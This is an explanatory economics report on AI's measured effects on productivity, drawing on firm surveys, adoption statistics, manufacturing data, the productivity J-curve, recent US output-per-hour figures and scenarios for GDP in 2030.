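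A firm also has to establish that its AI is good enough to leave unchecked. With these numbers, it would have to check 352 drafts in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident of that. An insurer with 5,000 claims a year would reach that number in less than four weeks. An office that writes 20 reports a month would need about 18 months, and its supplier might replace the AI model before then. This is another reason small users may adopt intermediate systems late.

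People who trust AI too much save time but do worse work. Lijo cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues that gave management consultants a task chosen because AI handled it badly. Those with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer. To compare the two effects, Lijo divides the time saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks with an uncaught error. If AI saves an insurer 6 minutes per claim but one more claim in a hundred has an uncaught error, the insurer gains only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

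### Redesign, competition and slow effects

An experiment that gives AI to individual workers measures its value within the existing organization. It can't show what an insurer would gain by rebuilding its claims process around AI, or by giving AI a whole sequence of steps as in the task-chaining model. To test a redesign, researchers would need to compare whole departments or firms. Microsoft's trial had thousands of workers but only 66 firms, so comparing half the firms with the other half could probably have detected only large effects.

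Experiments within firms also leave out competition. If one insurer uses AI to settle claims faster, it may win customers from its rivals, which raises its own output but not the industry's. If all insurers do the same, they may have to pass their savings on as lower prices, which would benefit the wider economy without raising any insurer's profits. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make the related point that a firm whose novices become more productive might hire more of them, or it might develop AI that replaces them.

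Effects that take years to appear are the hardest to capture. Brynjolfsson and Hitt found that the large returns on computers took five to seven years to appear, so a six-month trial would have missed them. A trial of AI could run longer, but the systems would change while it ran. The support workers started using their GPT-3 assistant in 2020, and the study of it appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, after OpenAI had released far more capable models.

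## Surveys and records of firms using AI

Unlike trials, surveys and company records can cover thousands of firms over several years, using whatever AI they choose. By the fall of 2026, about a quarter of American firms used AI, and just over half of American employees used it at work. Most of those firms used it for only a few kinds of work. In a survey around the start of 2026, nearly nine in ten executives said that AI had not yet changed their firm's productivity.

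### How many firms and workers use AI

Every two weeks, the federal government asks about 200,000 businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The share that said yes stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). It then rose faster, reaching 24.6% in late September, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which charts the same survey.

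Large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, averaged the six latest surveys for each size of firm. Of firms with at least 250 employees, 40.7% used AI, compared with 21.1% of those with five to nine. The rate for firms with one to four employees was slightly higher, at 23.3%. Fixed integration costs would make adoption lowest among the smallest firms. Since it isn't, many of them probably use products that need almost no integration, such as chatbots.

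The polling company Gallup surveys employees instead of firms. The table combines August 2026 figures from Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* with August 2025 figures from Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

| How often employees use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Daily | 10% | 16% |
| At least a few times a week | 23% | 32% |
| At least a few times a year | 45% | 53% |

The number of daily AI users grew by 60% in a year, while the total number of users grew by 18%. Daily users rose from 22% of all users in 2025 to 30% a year later. Intensity of use is therefore rising faster than first use, as it did among the organizations that pay for ChatGPT Enterprise. Daily use is highest in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and ranges from 8% to 17% in the other seven industries that Gallup tracks.

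### Why the rates differ

Other sources give much higher rates for firms. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives in four countries for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of firms used AI. They note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares the official American survey with a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey and with payment records from Ramp, a corporate card company.

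| Who is counted | What counts as use | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| American firms | Any business function in the past two weeks | September 2026 | 24.6% |
| American employees | At least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| American firms that pay through Ramp | A payment for AI during the month | September 2026 | 55.9% |
| Firms in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Current use of any type of AI | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% |
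| Organizations in McKinsey's survey | Regular use in at least one function | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Much of the variation in estimates of AI adoption comes from differences in which firms are sampled. More than a third of McKinsey's respondents work at organizations with over $1 billion in revenue, and few American firms are that large. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of "all businesses" were paying for AI in September, but this figure comes from Ramp's records, which cover only its own customers. Those customers may be quicker than most firms to buy new software.

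The wording of the question also affects the reported rate. Until November 2025, the official survey asked whether a business used AI in "producing goods or services." An insurer that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully say no. The bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, and the rate for the largest firms rose from about 12% in September 2025 to about 30% in February 2026. Willison reports another change in October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence" instead of AI. The figures here predate that change, and later ones may not be comparable.

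Counts of firms also give a tiny shop the same weight as a bank. Suppose nine firms have 10 employees each and a tenth has 110. If only the tenth uses AI, 10% of firms use it, but that firm employs 55% of the workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that the share of firms using AI around the end of 2025 was 18%, or 32% when weighted by employment.

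Even that is lower than the rate workers report. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that about 41% of people in another survey said they used generative AI for work in late 2025. Some employees use AI that their firm has never formally adopted. The working paper finds both this and the opposite case, where a firm has adopted AI but its workers don't use it for their own tasks.

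### How much of the work involves AI

Firms that use AI tend to use it narrowly. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of them used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing, and two thirds used it only to help people with tasks, not to take tasks over. The executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues reported using AI themselves for an average of 1.5 hours in a typical week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

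AI budgets are small as well. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 734 financial executives at American firms. The median firm with fewer than 500 employees expected to spend $12,500 on AI in 2026, and the median larger firm expected to spend $300,000. The medians per employee were $357 and $258 respectively, or roughly $20 to $30 a month, about the price of a chatbot subscription. Subscriptions, services and training made up 65% of AI spending at the smaller firms and 54% at the larger ones.

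The insurer in the earlier example paid $180,000 just to integrate AI into claims intake. A firm with a budget of $12,500 can give its staff a chatbot but can't rebuild a process around an agent. Gallup's survey results are consistent with this. In May 2026, 65% of employees whose organizations had introduced AI said it had improved their own productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

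Frequent users also tell Gallup that they spend less time searching and writing, but most report no change in collaboration (Kemp 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*). Workers in the Copilot trial similarly saved time on email but not on meetings.

### What executives say they have gained

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks, which already survey executives regularly and check who they are. They asked executives how AI had affected employment and sales per employee at their firm over the past three years, and what effect they expected over the next three. Baslandze and colleagues asked executives about single years. The executives chose a range, such as an increase of 1% to 5%, for how much AI had changed revenue, employment, output per worker and other results.

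| | Four-country survey | American survey |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | Nearly 6,000 | 734 |
| Productivity gain so far | None at 89% of firms over three years | 0.6% on average in 2025 |
| Expected productivity gain | 1.4% over three years | 1.8% in 2026 |
| Expected change in employment | −0.7% over three years | Less than −0.4% in 2026 |

The results for past gains are compatible. If 89% of firms gained nothing and the other 11% gained about 5% each, the average gain would be about 0.6%.

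American executives in the four-country survey expected a productivity gain of 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year. That would noticeably raise national productivity growth, but by far less than the surge in Barnett's model. The gain would also come sooner than Acemoglu's formula implies. He estimated 0.66% over ten years, although his figure is for total factor productivity.

Baslandze and colleagues measured productivity in two ways. The 0.6% in the table comes from subtracting the change in employment that executives attributed to AI from the change in revenue. The executives' direct estimates of the change in output per worker were higher, averaging 1.8% for 2025 and 3.0% for 2026 in the March draft.

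The economists think the gap mostly reflects delayed revenue. Staff may finish tasks faster while the firm is still experimenting and learning, and the extra sales come later. They point out that the direct estimates for 2025 closely match the revenue-based gains expected for 2026. But the same executives gave both answers at the same time, so the match shows only that they expected revenue to follow.

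Some of the time saved may never turn into revenue, and executives may overestimate how much AI helps, as METR's programmers did.

The expected gains look very large next to the spending. A firm with the survey's median revenue of $46 million and median staff of 118 takes in about $390,000 per worker. A 1.8% gain would be worth about $7,000 per worker, while the median AI budget of $35,000 is about $300 per worker. This comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but few investments bring in over $20 of revenue for each dollar spent. Either the executives were too optimistic, or most of the cost is staff time that firms don't record as AI spending.

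Firms with the largest revenue gains tended to have invested in AI to improve products or reach customers, while firms that invested to cut labor costs showed no clear gain. Some of the new customers probably came from rivals, so adding up the firms' answers could overstate the gain to the economy.

AI has so far added little to capital per worker at these firms. Using the growth equation given earlier, Baslandze and colleagues attribute only about 15% of the expected 1.8% gain to capital per worker, compared with about half of the gain in the computer boom of the 1990s. Firms bought computers then, but they rent AI, and the expensive equipment belongs to a few technology companies that run data centers.

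### Can executives predict what AI will do?

Firms have become better at predicting whether they will use AI. TechInformed describes a working paper by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that compared businesses' plans with their AI use six months later. Plans from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share of AI users would rise by more than a quarter, but it rose by 14%. In the fourth quarter of 2025, over 20% of businesses intended to use AI within six months, and just over 21% did. The Federal Reserve (2026) found a similar match between plans and use for the first half of 2025.

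These forecasts are about the use of AI, which a manager largely controls, and benefits are harder to predict. The same working paper found that early adopters' reasons for using AI did not consistently match later outcomes in their industries. Baslandze and colleagues show that the executives in their sample have a good record of forecasting sales a year ahead, but those forecasts rest mostly on long experience of ordinary business conditions, and nobody has comparable experience with AI agents.

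Executives in the four-country survey expected AI to cut employment by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%.

### Records of pay, jobs and company results

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), cited by Yotzov and colleagues, used records of pay and employment instead of executives' impressions. They estimated that AI chatbots had close to no effect on earnings or employment in Denmark as of 2024, either for individual workers or for whole workplaces.

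That result is strong evidence against large early effects on Danish jobs, but it is weaker evidence about productivity. Suppose chatbots saved each office worker an hour a week. If the workers used that time to write better letters, or if their employers kept the benefit as profit, pay and staffing would stay the same. The data also end before AI agents could do long tasks.

American company accounts show a similar pattern for a later period. Peck reports that revenue per worker and profit margins have been flat at the largest listed companies, apart from seven technology giants. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, concluded that AI had brought no financial payoff outside technology. His conclusion goes too far, because competition may have led companies to pass some of the savings on to customers as lower prices. A gain of 0.6% would also be hard to detect because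 many other things affect revenue.

### The dip after adoption in manufacturing

Productivity can fall when a firm starts to use AI. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used official data on tens of thousands of American manufacturing plants and firms. The AI in these data is mostly industrial technology, such as cameras that spot faulty parts and software that predicts when a machine will break. About 23% of plants used some AI by 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

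The economists estimated the size of the dip in three ways:

- They compared plants that used AI to different degrees in 2021, allowing for differences in size, age, equipment, management and other technology. Plants whose AI use was one standard deviation higher, a measure of how widely plants vary, were 1.33 percentage points less productive.
- They compared the same firms in 2012 and 2017. Productivity fell by about 2% for a similar increase in AI use.
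- They used plant managers' answers about skills to predict which plants would use more AI. This method gave a fall of 0.59 on a logarithmic scale, or about 45%.

The last figure, a fall of 0.59 in the logarithm of productivity, is a drop of about 45%, since e^(−0.59) is about 0.55. The study and MIT Sloan's *The 'productivity paradox' of AI adoption in manufacturing firms* both give it as around 60 percentage points.

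The 45% estimate is hard to believe as a typical effect. It applies to about 3% of plants, which would have used a lot of AI only if their managers saw no shortage of AI skills. Managers who saw no shortage reported about 8% more AI use than managers who saw one. The method divides a small difference in productivity by this small difference in use, which magnifies any flaw in the comparison more than tenfold. A manager who has seriously tried AI may be more likely to notice that the plant lacks the skills for it, so plants that reported a shortage could have been better run in the first place.

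McElheran and colleagues anticipated such objections. They controlled for management practices and education, and they checked two kinds of plant where AI skills made no difference to AI use. Productivity at those plants was also unrelated to AI skills, as it should be if the method works. These checks make it more credible that productivity fell, but 1% to 2% is a safer estimate of the usual loss.

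The losses were concentrated in older plants. When these plants adopted AI, they dropped some of the routines that had kept production on track, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers and making sure everyone knew the production targets. The economists attribute about a third of the older plants' loss to this change. Plants that used more AI also had more half-finished goods waiting in the factory, bought more robots and employed fewer people.

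Firms that already used AI in 2017 grew faster than others until 2021, in sales, employment and output per worker. This comparison leaves out firms that did not survive, including any that failed after a costly attempt to adopt AI. Early adopters may also have been more ambitious in other ways. The comparison is therefore good evidence that a dip after adoption need not last, but weaker evidence that AI caused the later growth.

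An office would probably have a similar dip only if it reorganized its work. Giving an insurer's clerks a chatbot disrupts little because their routines stay the same. But an insurer that hands claims intake to an AI agent may lose the informal checks that experienced clerks made, and may take months to notice which ones mattered. The resulting dip would be a real loss of output, whereas much of the early loss in the economy-wide J-curve is a measurement problem.

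### Are firms waiting on purpose?

A firm may not have adopted AI because it is waiting for a better system, which the option value of waiting can justify. It may instead find integration too expensive, not know what AI could do, or have no work that AI would improve. In all four cases, the firm gives the same answer when a survey asks whether it uses AI. Researchers could distinguish the cases by how firms respond to different events.

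| Why the firm has not adopted | The next AI system is delayed by two years | A supplier integrates today's system for free | A similar firm proves that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is waiting for a better system | Adopts | Adopts | No change |
| Integration would cost too much even if AI stopped improving | No change | Adopts | No change |
| It doesn't know what AI could do | No change | Might try it | Adopts |
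| AI has little to offer it | No change | No change | No change |

If integration were free, firms waiting for the next AI system would adopt the current one, and so would firms that can't afford integration now. An insurer that pays nothing for integration loses nothing by using today's system until the next one arrives. Only firms' responses to news about the next system would show which ones are waiting.

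Baslandze and colleagues cite an experiment by Menkhoff (2025) in which telling firms about AI's potential to raise productivity changed their beliefs and increased adoption. The information did not make AI any better or cheaper, so at least some firms had held back because they knew too little about it.

The evidence on cost and lack of benefit comes from managers' own explanations. About 43% of managers at the manufacturing plants named cost as a barrier to AI, 28% had trouble identifying a use for it, and 12% lacked the expertise. Only about 1% were worried about uncertain regulations or industry standards. These answers date from 2021 and concern factory equipment, so cost is probably less of a barrier to adopting a chatbot.

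Among firms in the American executive survey that had not invested in AI by the end of 2025, 42% said the technology was too immature, and 36% said their workers weren't trained to use it. Firms waiting for better AI would be likely to call it too immature, but so would firms that tried it and found it useless. It would be better to ask whether a firm would invest today if it knew that no better system would appear for three years, because a firm that is waiting would say yes.

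Gandhi and colleagues find that firms more exposed to generative AI cut investment after late 2022, and they interpret the cut as waiting. This finding has the same weakness. The most exposed firms include many in software and finance, and interest rates rose sharply during 2022. Some of these firms had also expanded quickly during the pandemic and had other reasons to cut back. To show that expectations about AI caused the cuts, the researchers would need to know what managers expected and show that firms expecting faster progress cut the most.

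None of these studies isolates deliberate waiting. Weiss's research on circuit board makers is still the closest, because it recorded what firms expected. The small budgets in the executive survey fit the other explanations as well as they fit a mild form of waiting, in which firms rent chatbots now and put off deeper changes.

Peck notes that when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, it listed organizations' "natural resistance to change" as an obstacle to its growth. A supplier has an interest in blaming its customers for slow adoption, and what looks like resistance may be sensible waiting. Still, a recruiter told Peck that some companies were replacing 20% to 30% of their senior executives because those executives couldn't make the change to AI.

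### Software development as the fast case

Software development is the clearest case so far of AI changing office work quickly. Gallup found that 44% of technology industry employees used AI daily in August 2026, compared with 16% of all employees. Not all of these technology employees are programmers, but Gallup also found that productivity benefits are highest among people who use AI for coding or automation.

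Even if AI writes all of an engineer's code, the rest of the job still limits output. Suppose an engineer spent 40% of the week writing code and the rest deciding what to build, reviewing and fixing problems. If AI cut the writing time to zero and the other work took as long as before, the engineer would finish about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6). AI may speed up the other work too, but the amount of code doesn't measure that speedup. Programs can also become longer without becoming more useful.

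Besides being easy to test, as described earlier, software had several features that made AI cheap to integrate:

- **Programmers already checked each other's work.** In most companies, a colleague reviews a change before it goes into the product. An agent's code could go through the same review, so firms didn't need to invent a new control.
- **Mistakes were easy to undo.** Programmers keep every earlier version of their code and try out changes on a separate copy. A firm can let an agent make mistakes there without harming a customer.
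- **The users could adapt the tools themselves.** An insurance clerk needs the computer department to connect AI to the claims system. A programmer can often make such a connection in an afternoon.
- **New models fitted into old tools.** A programmer can often switch to a better model by changing a setting. In Tewari's model, this is a high ρ: the firm keeps most of the benefit of later progress and has little reason to wait.

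The scientific sites that were first to replace their mainframes in the early 1990s had a similar advantage, because the change affected few other people's jobs.

An insurer could create some of these conditions by testing an agent on thousands of old claims with known outcomes, and by holding each payment for a day so that a person can stop it. But software teams already had tests, reviews and records long before AI could write code, while the insurer would have to pay to set up its own as part of its integration cost. It still couldn't take back a letter that wrongly told a customer her claim had been rejected.

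## National productivity statistics

If programmers and other heavy users of AI get more done, the extra output should eventually show up in national statistics. American output per hour has grown faster since 2023 than in the previous two decades. Economists disagree about how much AI has contributed, partly because a prominent theory predicts that official figures will miss the early gains.

### The productivity J-curve

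*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) describes how uncounted investment distorts measured productivity. When an insurer buys a server, statisticians record an investment. When it pays its own clerks to write procedures for an AI system and train their colleagues, statisticians count the clerks' hours as an input but don't count the resulting procedures and skills as output. Productivity therefore looks too low while firms are making these investments. Later, when the new process helps produce more insurance, statisticians count the extra output but not the process as an input, so productivity looks too high. On a graph, the error first dips below zero and then rises above it, roughly like the letter J.

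For example, an insurer has 100 workers who each handle 1,000 claims a year. In year 1, ten of them stop handling claims to build a new process. This lets the insurer handle 4,000 extra claims a year for three years, until a new AI system makes the process obsolete.

| Year | Claims handled | Process built, valued in claims | Measured total factor productivity | Corrected total factor productivity |
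|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90,000 | 10,000 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 to 4 | 104,000 | 0 | 104 | 100 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, the process is treated as equipment and valued at its cost, the 10,000 claims its builders could have handled instead. It earns just under 10% a year, about what an ordinary investment might earn, so the insurer never becomes more efficient. Yet the insurer's measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 16%. Output per hour really is 4% higher in years 2 to 4 than at the start, but it is a mistake to credit this gain to better technology instead of to the earlier work of building the process.

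The error almost disappears if firms take turns. If a quarter of insurers are building each year while the rest benefit from what they built earlier, measured productivity averages (90 + 3 × 104)/4 = 100.5 every year. Growth figures go wrong only when this hidden investment speeds up or slows down. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, express the error as

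measured growth − corrected growth = θ × gA − θ × (gI − gK)

where gA is measured growth of total factor productivity, θ is hidden investment's share of value added, gI is the growth of hidden investment, and gK is the growth of ordinary capital. Suppose θ is 5%, gA is 1% and gK is 3%. If hidden investment grows by 15% a year, official figures understate growth by 0.55 percentage points. If it stops growing, they overstate growth by 0.2 points.

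### How large the error has been

Economists estimate hidden investment from stock prices. If firms with an extra $1 of software are worth an extra $3, the other $2 may be the value of the skills and processes they built around it.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, after correcting for assets linked to computer hardware and software. In an earlier draft (2018), they estimated the gap at 11.3% for the end of 2004. They found a larger effect for software than for hardware, and a small but growing effect for AI.

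The two figures imply that official statistics understated growth by about 0.3 points a year between 2004 and 2017. This understatement explains little of the slowdown after the computer boom. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, puts total factor productivity growth at 2% a year in 1996–2004 and 0.5% in 2005–22.

Bounfour and colleagues applied the method to listed firms in five countries from 2006 to 2020 and found a much larger error in the United States. Hidden investment linked to software lowered measured American growth by up to 1.4 percentage points a year, twice the earlier study's post-2006 peak of 0.7. With research and organizational spending included, the error reached 1.6 points in 2019. The software error was mostly below 0.4 points in Germany and Britain and close to zero in France and Japan.

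The American figure is uncertain. The economists had no data on each firm's software, so they mostly assumed that each firm had the same ratio of software to size as its industry. Where a country's estimate was implausibly low, they replaced it with an estimate for all five countries. The method also assumes that investors value firms correctly and that the extra value comes from hidden assets, but a company with few competitors can be worth far more than its assets cost even if it has invested nothing in training.

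The study also found a less pronounced J-curve than the theory predicts. American growth was understated for almost the entire period, so the payoff phase had not arrived by 2020. France invested 16% of its value added, close to the American share of 16.3%, but had only a small measurement error. Bounfour and colleagues suggest that European and Japanese firms rely on American software and avoid costly reorganization, but they acknowledge that the missing J-curves need more study.

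### Current American figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Output grew at that rate while hours worked stayed the same. Output per hour was 2.4% higher than a year earlier.

Labor productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% between late 2007 and late 2019. This is a clear improvement, but only about equal to the 2.2% average since 1947. Manufacturing did not contribute to the latest gains, as its output per hour fell by 0.1% over the year.

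A single quarter is a poor guide to the trend. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series, which covers nearly the same businesses, shows output per hour growing at annual rates of 4.6%, 2.3%, 0.1% and 1.2% in the four quarters before the latest one. Revisions can also be large:

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
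| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

The latest revision came mostly from higher output. In March 2026, by contrast, the Bureau of Labor Statistics left its output estimates unchanged but lowered its estimates of hours worked for six consecutive quarters, which raised measured productivity.

Quarterly productivity figures are so noisy that economists need years to confirm a gradual improvement. If quarterly growth rates typically differ from the trend by 2 points, the average of 16 quarters has a standard error of 2/√16 = 0.5 points. Economists would then need about four years of data to clearly distinguish a 1-point rise in the trend from chance. They could detect a 5-point jump within two quarters, provided it lasted. The fast growth in the third quarter of 2025 did not last, so the similar growth in 2026 is not yet evidence of a jump.

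### Has the payoff phase begun?

Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, argued in February 2026 that the United States was moving from an investment phase to a "harvest phase." Ma (2026) reports in *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* that the government had just cut its estimate of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, while output was still growing at a healthy pace. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He added that it would take several more periods of sustained growth to confirm a new trend.

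The figure for productivity growth in 2025 depends on how one measures the year. Used Car News' *Productivity Jumped in Q4* gives the government's first estimates as 2.8% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025, but 2.2% from the 2024 average to the 2025 average.

Frey, who doubts that AI will match the computer boom, cites a San Francisco Fed measure that grew by just 0.2% in a year. The series he describes is total factor productivity, adjusted for how intensively firms use their workers and machines, though he calls it labor productivity. The adjustment removes temporary effects such as the rise in output per hour when an insurer's clerks rush through a backlog without having found a better way to process claims.

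The two economists are therefore citing different things. The table uses the San Francisco Fed's later figures to break down growth in output per hour over the year to the second quarter of 2026.

| Source of growth | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More equipment and skills per hour worked | 0.9 |
| Running people and machines harder | 1.5 |
| Adjusted total factor productivity | −0.4 |
| Total growth in output per hour | 2.0 |

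These figures are evidence against Brynjolfsson's claim that the payoff has begun. In the payoff phase of a J-curve, measured total factor productivity should overstate true productivity, but it fell slightly. The J-curve itself could still be right, because the fall would fit an economy still in the building phase.

However, the adjusted series is even noisier than output per hour. Its growth swung from an annual rate of 2.4% in the third quarter of 2025 to about −2% in the first half of 2026. American technology is unlikely to have suddenly got worse, and economists can't observe effort directly, so some of the swing probably comes from errors in the adjustment.

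Averages over longer periods are more reliable. Li finds that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, up from 1.5% in 2005–22. Investment and more intensive use of workers and machines contributed 1.3 percentage points of that growth, nearly double their earlier contribution. Total factor productivity contributed 0.7 points, up from 0.5. Better technology therefore explains about a fifth of the increase in growth.

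Weak total factor productivity growth does not rule out a boom. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that divides history into periods of high and low growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the model gives a 57% chance that the economy is in a high-growth period if it uses output per hour, but 21% if it uses total factor productivity. With data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way, the results were also mixed, and output per hour again gave the more hopeful signal. But this is a single case, chosen because a boom followed, so it doesn't show how often similar mixed signals appear without a boom following.

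### Did AI cause the improvement?

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board think the improvement mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. This fits surveys of firms, which found that most American firms still didn't use AI in 2026 and that those that did used it narrowly.

If American firms spent the 2010s building processes around new software, the J-curve implies that some of the growth since 2020 could be the payoff from that work. Bounfour and colleagues make a similar argument about the service industries. The payoff phase that Brynjolfsson attributes to AI could then be real but have come from the earlier work on software.

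Economists can also check whether productivity has improved most in the industries that use AI most. The results conflict:

- Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, sorted industries into three groups by their exposure to AI. The most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, had faster productivity growth, but the trends in all three groups had been fairly steady over time.
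- Li compared industries' contributions to national productivity growth in 2024–25 with those in 2006–19. Of the four industries with the highest AI adoption, only professional services contributed noticeably more than before. Information, finance and education did not.
- The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) reports that since the arrival of generative AI, productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual and much faster than in the whole economy.

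The last two results can both be true, because an industry's contribution depends on its size as well as its productivity. The information sector also includes companies that sell AI or software containing it. Carollo and colleagues note that AI developers now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. When customers pay an AI developer more, output per hour can rise in the information sector even if the customers gain nothing. Industries that mainly buy AI, such as finance, are therefore a better test, and the evidence there is weak.

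Estimates of AI's effect on productivity depend partly on when researchers assume that AI use became widespread. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the results are less robust when that date changes. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful link across the whole economy, although it found gains of about 30% in two specific uses, as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman finds 'no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity'*. By the cost-share rule, large gains in a few uses can easily go undetected in a national average.

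### Building data centers and using AI

AI can raise GDP before it helps anyone work faster, because companies have to build data centers and fill them with computers. This spending counts as output when it happens. Economists who want to know what AI is worth to its users have to separate three effects:

1. Construction workers and equipment makers produce more while the building lasts.
2. The finished data centers add to the country's stock of capital, which raises output per hour through the growth equation given earlier.
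3. Firms that use the AI produce more with the same labor and capital.

Only the third effect resembles the gains that experiments measure. The first effect can raise output per hour on its own if the work involves expensive equipment and few people. For example, if an economy produces 100 units in 100 hours and a data center boom adds 1 unit of output and half an hour of work, output per hour rises to 101/100.5, a gain of 0.5%, before anyone has used the data centers.

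This effect also fades quickly. If the boom continues at the same size the next year, output stays at 101 and growth from this source is zero, and if the boom ends, growth from this source is negative. A slowdown in data center spending could therefore lower productivity growth even while office workers get more out of AI.

Imports reduce the amount that AI investment adds to GDP. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $6 billion of that goes to imported equipment, GDP rises by only $4 billion. Soto and colleagues estimated the contribution of software, data centers, power facilities and computers after allowing for trade. From 2025 to early 2026, these investments added meaningfully to GDP growth, but the amount varied widely from quarter to quarter because imports sometimes offset much of the spending. The estimate also includes some software and computers unrelated to AI,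 so it doesn't isolate the contribution of the AI boom.

In November 2026, Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said that data center investment was raising demand and inflation now, while productivity gains might come later (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*). He gave no date for those gains.

### What would count against the J-curve

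National data can't refute the J-curve while the gains are still missing. Suppose the ten workers in the earlier example build a process that never works. The insurer still handles 90,000 claims in year 1, so its figures look the same as if the process were going to succeed. The two cases differ only from year 2 onwards, and a supporter of the theory can always reply that the gains are still to come.

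Stock prices are an unreliable basis for correcting productivity statistics for hidden assets. If investors are too optimistic about AI, firms' high market values will look like evidence of such assets. The more investors overestimate AI, the more the correction would raise measured productivity.

Other gaps in the statistics can hide real gains. Soto and colleagues point out that statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If AI lets an insurer cut its prices and the official price index misses the cut, the insurer appears to produce less. But statistics had similar flaws before AI, so anyone who uses such errors to explain missing gains needs to show that the errors have grown.

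Researchers can check the size of the hidden investment before it pays off. To hide a full point of growth every year, the investment must rise each year by about 1% of value added. In the American executive survey, the median AI budget was only about 0.08% of the median firm's revenue. Even if firms also put staff time worth ten times that budget into new processes, the total would be under 1% of revenue, or about 1.7% of value added if value added is half of revenue. Building up to this level over three years would have hidden a little over half a point of growth a year. The factor of ten is a guess, and a few technology giants may invest far more than the median firm. Records of how employees spend their time could replace the guess. If the true factor were closer to one, the J-curve could explain very little.

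Later evidence could be more decisive. If the theory is right, firms that put the most work into reorganizing around AI should become more productive than similar firms that didn't. Large returns on computers took about seven years to appear, so if there is still no difference after that long, it would count heavily against the theory. Soto and colleagues suggest watching whether productivity grows faster in the most exposed industries than in others, though those industries may differ for other reasons. The theory also predicts that measured productivity will improve when firms stop increasing their hidden investment. If firms cut back on AI training and redesign and productivity growth stays low for years, they probably built little of value.

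It helps to set tests of productivity forecasts in advance. Marketplace (2025) describes a $400 bet between Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon on how much American productivity will grow this decade. They registered the bet on a public website with a deadline, so neither can keep postponing the date on which their forecast is judged. But the bet covers growth from any cause, so Brynjolfsson could win because of software that firms installed before ChatGPT existed.

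## Scenarios and forecasts of when the gains arrive

A single paper from September 2026 puts American GDP in 2030 anywhere from 1.6% to 32% above what it would be without AI. Other forecasters differ at least as much. Much of the disagreement is about adoption. Some forecasters expect people to take many years to put AI to use, while others treat a task as automated as soon as AI can do it.

### Three scenarios for 2030

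*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the American economy for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. The model describes AI with four main numbers. Capability is the share of the economy's tasks that AI can help with or do, weighted by pay. Adoption is the share of that work for which people use AI. Autonomy is the share of AI's work that it does in place of a worker rather than alongside one. The saving is how much more productive AI makes each task.

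| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Adoption | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Tasks done with AI (capability × adoption) | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Autonomy | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
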